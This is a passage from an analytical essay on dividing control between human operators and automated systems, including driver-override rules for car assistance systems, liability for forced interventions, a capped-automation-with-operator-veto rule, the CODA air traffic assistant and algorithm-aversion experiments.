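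Lawmakers have accepted automatic intervention, but not hard protection, which the operator can't override. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and responds if the driver exceeds it. A carmaker can choose a warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control, but the driver must be able to override the system and switch it off. Drivers must also be able to override automatic emergency braking. In practice, though, a driver who is looking at a phone won't override a stop that takes two seconds.

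### Who answers for a forced intervention

The argument from accountability seems to count against letting a machine take control without the driver's consent. If the driver is responsible for a crash, the driver would have to answer for what the machine did. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, under which drivers "shall in all circumstances" have their vehicles under control, and acknowledge that automatic action would be impermissible if a human always had to be in control. An amendment in force since 2016 has eased the conflict by treating assistance systems as compatible with the convention if they meet international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

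Allowing a machine to intervene doesn't settle who should be held responsible when an intervention does harm. Inagaki and Sheridan say only that it may be unwise to blame a person who had almost no time to act. The ordering of responsibility, authority and ability gives a more definite answer. A driver whose steering the software has cancelled is unable to change lanes, and so shouldn't be held responsible for failing to avoid the petrol lorry. Responsibility should pass to the company that decided when the software would cancel the steering.

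Attributing the harm should also be easier than under a trust-based rule, because a forced intervention has a definite start and end. An investigator can then check whether there was a car in the next lane, which is much simpler than determining whether an operator trusted the machine.

Soft protection makes responsibility less clear. A driver who pushes through a stiff wheel and hits another car has overruled a correct warning and should answer for that. But a driver might instead give in to a mistaken intervention and hit the lorry. The manufacturer could say that the driver was free to push harder. A jury might agree, even if the driver had only half a second to interpret the stiffness, since people in the experiments by Awad and colleagues blamed machines less when a human could have stepped in. A manufacturer could then prefer soft protection because it moves blame to the driver, whether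 or not it is safer.

Making manufacturers pay for every harmful intervention would remove that advantage and give them a reason to reduce false alarms. It could also make them too reluctant to let the car intervene. If the manufacturer pays when the car brakes needlessly but the driver pays when it fails to brake, the manufacturer pays least when its software rarely intervenes. To avoid this, the law would have to hold manufacturers liable both for needless stops and for missed emergencies that a reasonable system would have caught.

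The driver's consent also can't settle whether the machine may take control, because a needless stop may injure someone in the car behind and an inattentive driver may injure someone in front. This makes it more important to compare the crashes prevented with the crashes caused.

### Time, incapacity and measurable hazards

The case for taking control without consent depends heavily on how much time is available. In the braking example, if the car must brake within half a second, practically no driver will respond to a warning in time, so a warning prevents practically none of the accidents, while automatic braking prevents 93%. If there are four seconds and 95% of drivers respond, the warning prevents 88%. Automatic braking would still prevent 5 more accidents per 100 emergencies, but at the lower of the two false-alarm rates above, it would be worth having only if fewer than about 5% of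 needless stops caused a crash.

Incapacity has the same effect as a shortage of time. An unconscious driver won't respond to a warning however early it comes, and has no present wishes for the machine to override. Incapacity can be difficult to detect. Closed eyes and a slack grip are fairly good evidence, but a driver who steers oddly may be ill or may be avoiding a pothole.

The hazard also has to be something the machine can measure. Software can calculate from distance and speed whether a car is about to hit the one in front. It is much worse at judging whether a driver is crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through, or speeding up to escape a lorry drifting into their lane. Whether such a manoeuvre is right depends partly on the driver's reasons, so a machine that can't detect those reasons should let the driver override it.

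Even a strong case for intervening covers only the few seconds that the hazard lasts. The driver's mistake doesn't by itself justify leaving the machine in control afterwards. Many remotely driven robots need even less authority than a car, because they can stop safely and wait. A warehouse robot that is about to hit someone should stop without asking, but once it has stopped, there is usually time to ask the operator what to do next.

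## Letting the operator refuse automation without letting trust alone extend it

Most decisions about who controls a machine allow more time than an emergency stop, so the operator can have a say in them. A designer can provide this without relying on the operator's trust by combining a ceiling with a veto. Tests of the machine fix the most control it may have in each kind of situation. The operator may accept less, but can't grant more. In symbols,

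machine's share = min(c, r)

where c is the largest share that the tests support and r is the largest share that the operator accepts. In the earlier corridor example, c was 0.6, so the machine could get less than that but never more. An operator who thinks the ceiling is too low can ask for more tests, and the ceiling rises if the machine passes them.

Parts of this rule have precedents. Flemisch and colleagues limit authority to ability, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to decline to use a system. The closest design is CODA, a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers that Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. CODA is limited in which tasks it may take over, and controllers can veto each takeover. None of these sources states the whole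 rule, and using tested competence as the limit is a reconstruction.

### What refusals cost

Under this rule, the remotely driven robot from the earlier example may steer itself only on open stretches, where its software fails less often than the operator. The operator drives through all the clutter and may refuse the software's help in the open. If she refuses it on a share v of the open stretches, the failure rate is

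2.5 + 1.4v per cent

Each refusal on the open 70% of the ground raises the chance of failure from 1% to 3%. Refusing everywhere gives a 3.9% chance, the same as driving manually, which is the worst result the operator's choices can produce. Under trust-based allocation, the worst case was 5.7%.

The rule still works when the operator often judges poorly. If she refused automation as often as the controllers who rejected 24% of their own solutions, the failure rate would be 2.8%. Assigning control by trust gave a rate of about 3.5% when the trusted driver was the better one 70% of the time. The operator would have to refuse automation on more than two thirds of the open stretches to reach that rate.

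But this comparison makes the veto look better than it is. The ceiling alone, with no right to refuse, would give a failure rate of 2.5%, so in this example the veto only adds failures. Its justification has to come from acceptance, accountability or endorsement, or from something the operator knows that the tests missed.

The formula assumes that refusals are unrelated to the software's mistakes. Suppose instead that low sun blinds the camera on one open stretch in 20, and that the software fails 10.5% of the time on those stretches and 0.5% of the time on the others. Its average failure rate in the open is still 1%. An operator who refused automation only on the stretches with low sun would reduce the overall failure rate to 2.2%, which is lower than the ceiling achieves alone.

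### When the test or the fallback fails

The limit of 3.9% depends on two assumptions: that the competence test is right, and that manual control is an acceptable fallback.

Suppose engineers tested the robot in dry weather, and mud on the lens later raises the software's failure rate in the open to 5%, making the overall rate 5.3 − 1.4v per cent. An operator who never refuses now does worse than if she drove everywhere herself, and every refusal helps. The veto is more valuable when the test was wrong, but only if the operator notices the problem, and the participants in Holland and Neyedli's experiments hardly noticed when an aid gradually got worse. A safer design would also lower the ceiling whenever conditions differ from those in the tests.

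The ceiling can also be too low. If an update cuts the software's failure rate in clutter from 12% to 2%, keeping the operator in charge there until engineers repeat the tests results in 1.2 more failures per 100 stretches than using the software would. The operator may have good reasons to trust the update, but she still can't act on them under the rule. This drawback of ruling out the licence is greatest where software changes often and testing is slow.

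The second assumption fails when the operator can't take over. If a lagging video link makes her fail 30% of the time in the open, each refusal adds 29 percentage points, instead of 2, to the chance of failure on that stretch. The extreme case is a pilot who switches off the F-16's collision avoidance system and then blacks out. The pilot has refused the only help available, and skill at flying by hand doesn't make that refusal safe.

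A refusal should therefore take effect only when there is an acceptable alternative to the machine's control. The warehouse robot can stop, which delays work by a few minutes. A car can keep control until the driver shows signs of having taken over, as in the motorway design by Flemisch and colleagues. An aircraft heading for a hillside can't stop, so its software must be allowed to act first, though a conscious pilot can still override it.

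### Choosing the level or having it chosen

Automation is *adaptable* when the operator changes the division of control and *adaptive* when the system does. Veyrié and colleagues call a system *hybrid* if either can make the change. Trust-based allocation is adaptive, while the operator's veto is adaptable but can only be used to refuse automation, not to extend it.

The case for adaptable automation is strongest where operators would otherwise use none. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) report in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* that, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, distrust led to workers driving robots entirely by hand, although the robots had some autonomous abilities. Those operators had only brief training and worked for many hours in hazmat suits. Even a robot that could only drive itself down a clear corridor while they rested would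 have helped.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin then compared two ways of switching a robot between manual and autonomous driving. In one, only the operator could switch, while in the other the software could also switch whenever the robot's progress fell too far short of a route planner's estimate. With a simulated robot, shared switching improved navigation and performance on a second task, and reduced workload. With a physical robot, the operator and the software came into conflict over control. Shared switching can therefore work better than leaving the choice to the operator alone, but the operator and the software can also undo each other's decisions.

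A refusal that stays in force would prevent that conflict. The software could still suggest a switch, or start one within the ceiling, but after a refusal it would have to wait until the operator changed her mind or the robot reached a different kind of ground. Some of the performance that Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin found in simulation would be lost, because the software could no longer correct a mistaken refusal.

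People can also come to trust a system that takes control from them. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people drove a simulated robot to a disaster victim and back five times. Half shared the switching of control with the software, and half did all the switching themselves. On each run, a puzzle distracted the operator for 30 seconds, and noise in the robot's laser sensor made the software drive worse for another 30. Trust and understanding rose with practice, especially under shared switching. Each switch came with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, so the result may depend on operators knowing at once that control had changed. The researchers measured trust but didn't use it to determine who was in control.

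Operators who choose the level themselves may be slow to revise a refusal. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues describe an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which participants waited longer to return to autonomous driving after it became reliable again than they had waited to leave it. In the robot example, v would stay high after someone cleaned the lens.

Having a choice may matter to controllers for its own sake. Michèle Rieth's research, as reported in Aviation Today, found that controllers need to feel competent and in charge of decisions at work. They were more likely to lose that feeling when automation moved from handling information to making decisions, which is also where Bekier found his tipping point. Rieth concluded that adaptable automation could make the work suit people better without harming performance or workload, though the magazine gives no figures.

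The arguments from accountability and endorsement support adaptable automation because the operator chooses the level of automation. But choosing a level takes work, and an operator with no time to choose keeps the previous level, which may not be the one she would endorse now.

### Agreeing the terms in advance

An operator who is too busy to decide each time can agree beforehand on when the machine may take over a task. CODA, a European research project, does this for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. It uses what Veyrié and colleagues call *authority contracts*, which specify who may start a task and whose approval it needs. There are three modes:

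- In Manual mode, the assistant monitors the traffic and informs the controller, who allocates every task.
- In Proactive-Light mode, the assistant recommends taking over a task and waits for the controller's approval.
- In Proactive-Strong mode, the assistant takes over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

The assistant may take over only non-critical support tasks, and whether a task qualifies depends on its purpose. A speed change to smooth the flow of traffic may qualify, but only the controller may make the same change to keep two aircraft apart. The assistant can't take over any task for a flight in a suspected conflict.

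CODA selects the mode from three measures: the traffic, the number of routine tasks, and the controller's mental state, which it infers from signs of fatigue, stress and workload. Each measure has a level of 1, 2 or 3 now and a predicted level for the near future. The score for each measure is

w_c × current level + w_p × predicted level

where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, medium traffic now (2) and heavy traffic soon (3) give a score of 2.5. The software uses the highest of the three scores. That score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, so that the system doesn't flicker between modes. It can't enter Proactive-Strong unless it has a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

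CODA differs from the proposed rule in two ways. Its ceiling on automation depends on how critical a task is, so even software that had never made a mistake in separating aircraft couldn't take over that job. Its mode depends on how much help the controller seems to need, not on the controller's trust. Under both CODA and the proposed rule, a controller can refuse to let the software do a permitted task, but no amount of trust can let it do a forbidden one.

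The right to refuse automation of permitted tasks is useful because controllers often have information the software lacks. A controller may delay a routine instruction until, for example, a pilot has read back the last one or a neighbouring sector has agreed to a transfer. Software that detects only that the instruction is pending might take over the task at the wrong moment.

Eight instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience as a controller, took part in workshops on the design. Only two controllers attended the last workshop. They said the 5 seconds allowed for a veto was much too short, 10 would be better, and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started on it. Their complaint about the veto time is plausible because Proactive-Strong comes on when demand is high, which is when a controller has the least time to look at the assistant's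 screen. A controller who looks at it once every 20 seconds would see a 5-second window only a quarter of the time, and a 15-second window three quarters of the time.

Proactive-Light fits the argument from accountability well, because the controller approves each takeover and the system can record the approval. In Proactive-Strong, the software takes over unless the controller objects. A controller who misses the notice is in much the same position as the tired warehouse operator, although CODA's display shows who owns each task and why it moved. Under the argument from endorsement, a controller could accept the risk of missing a notice in advance, as part of a contract that reduces the load at busy times. That acceptance would mean little if managers imposed the contract and controllers could not choose to stay in Proactive-Light.

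It is uncertain whether the design would keep controllers using the assistant. Veyrié and colleagues report what controllers asked for, but don't claim that CODA reduces workload or improves performance. The controllers warned that they wouldn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work, so a veto that requires constant watching could make the assistant less acceptable to them.

### Letting people change the answer slightly

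A veto can be partial. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm more if they could change its answers slightly. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could earn more for accurate predictions, and they knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average. They had to decide at the start whether to use the model's predictions or their own.

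When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it, compared with 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount and 76% when they could change every prediction by up to 10 points. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately on average, because more of them used the model.

In a second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. That rose to 71% when they could change each prediction by up to 10 points, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Those who could change predictions by up to 10 points changed them by only 5 points on average.

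*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjustment helps by giving people a sense of control and by letting them correct what they see as errors. The second study favours the first reason, because a 2-point change can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had been free to modify the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

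A German replication got a similar result. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 people forecast a share price that averaged €100. The proportion choosing the algorithm rose from 44% to 69% when they could change its forecasts by up to €5. It rose to 58% when they could instead adjust one of the algorithm's inputs, but that increase could have been due to chance. The changes raised the average error only slightly, from €13.40 to €13.52. People who relied on their own forecasts had an average error of €18.28.

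Another replication, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (the original has the same main title), only partly confirmed the effect and reported difficulty reproducing it. Letting people choose how to train the algorithm also increased its use, but letting them change its inputs did not.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a less encouraging result. Its 292 participants made the same kind of prediction about students, but chose between an algorithm's recommendations and another person's, which were about equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't change the recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But their changes made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors.

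The alternatives to the algorithm can explain the different results. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the algorithm fell back on their own, worse predictions, so the gain from greater use easily outweighed the harm from some bad adjustments. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as good as the algorithm, so greater use didn't improve accuracy and the adjustments still did harm. Letting operators adjust the output is therefore a good way to reduce the harm from refusals when their fallback is clearly worse than the machine, but a poor way to catch the machine's mistakes.

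The robot's operator might be able to slow the robot down or make it pass obstacles at a greater distance, without taking over completely. Suppose she refused the software's help on 53% of open stretches when she couldn't adjust it and on 30% when she could, which are roughly the proportions of forecasters who rejected the model in the second study. The failure rate would fall from 3.2% to 2.9%. Her adjustments would cancel that gain only if they raised the software's failure rate in the open from 1% to about 1.7%. The forecasters chose only once, before starting, so operators who choose at every stretch may not behave like them.

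Letting the operator make small adjustments supports the argument from acceptance much more than the other two. If she can shift the robot's path by only 2 centimetres, it would be unfair to hold her responsible when it hits a pallet half a metre away. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers try giving users only the illusion of control. That might increase use, but it would be the worst design for accountability, because the operator could be blamed for something she only seemed to control. It would also rule out endorsement, which has to be informed.

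### When a refusal needs a reason

The robot example shows that refusing automation can cause harm, which a veto that needs no justification doesn't take into account. If a fleet of these robots crosses a million stretches and operators needlessly refuse the software's help on 24% of the open ones, there will be about 3,400 more failures. If one failure in a thousand injures somebody, about three more people will get hurt. Those people could reasonably ask why the operators refused the safer driver, and distrust alone would be a poor justification.

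Operators may also have motives for refusing that have nothing to do with safety. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) mathematically models a worker who can follow or override an algorithm. Skilled workers have more reason to disagree with the algorithm, so overriding it can make a worker look skilled. The worker then overrides it even when their own information is less accurate. This can be rational for the worker and still make the result worse, which weakens the assumption that someone with a reputation at stake will use a veto well.

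The simplest remedy would be to require a reason before each refusal, but that would also discourage good refusals. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were slightly more inclined to defer to the software when an override needed a supervisor's approval, even though the software was sometimes wrong. Writing a reason would also take time that an operator doesn't have in an emergency, such as after seeing a child behind a pallet.

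When a safe fallback is ready, it is better to let the refusal take effect at once and examine it later. Reviewers can run the software on recordings of the refused stretches and compare its failure rate there with its rate on accepted ones, though a recording can't always show what would have happened with the software in control. If the software fails more often on the refused stretches, engineers should lower the ceiling on automation there for everyone. If it doesn't, the operator may need training, or the machine may need to be made less annoying.

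If an operator keeps refusing automation needlessly and this puts other people at risk, an employer or regulator may be justified in limiting her veto. She would then have less authority over the machine, so whoever limited the veto should take over responsibility for what the machine does when she can no longer refuse it.
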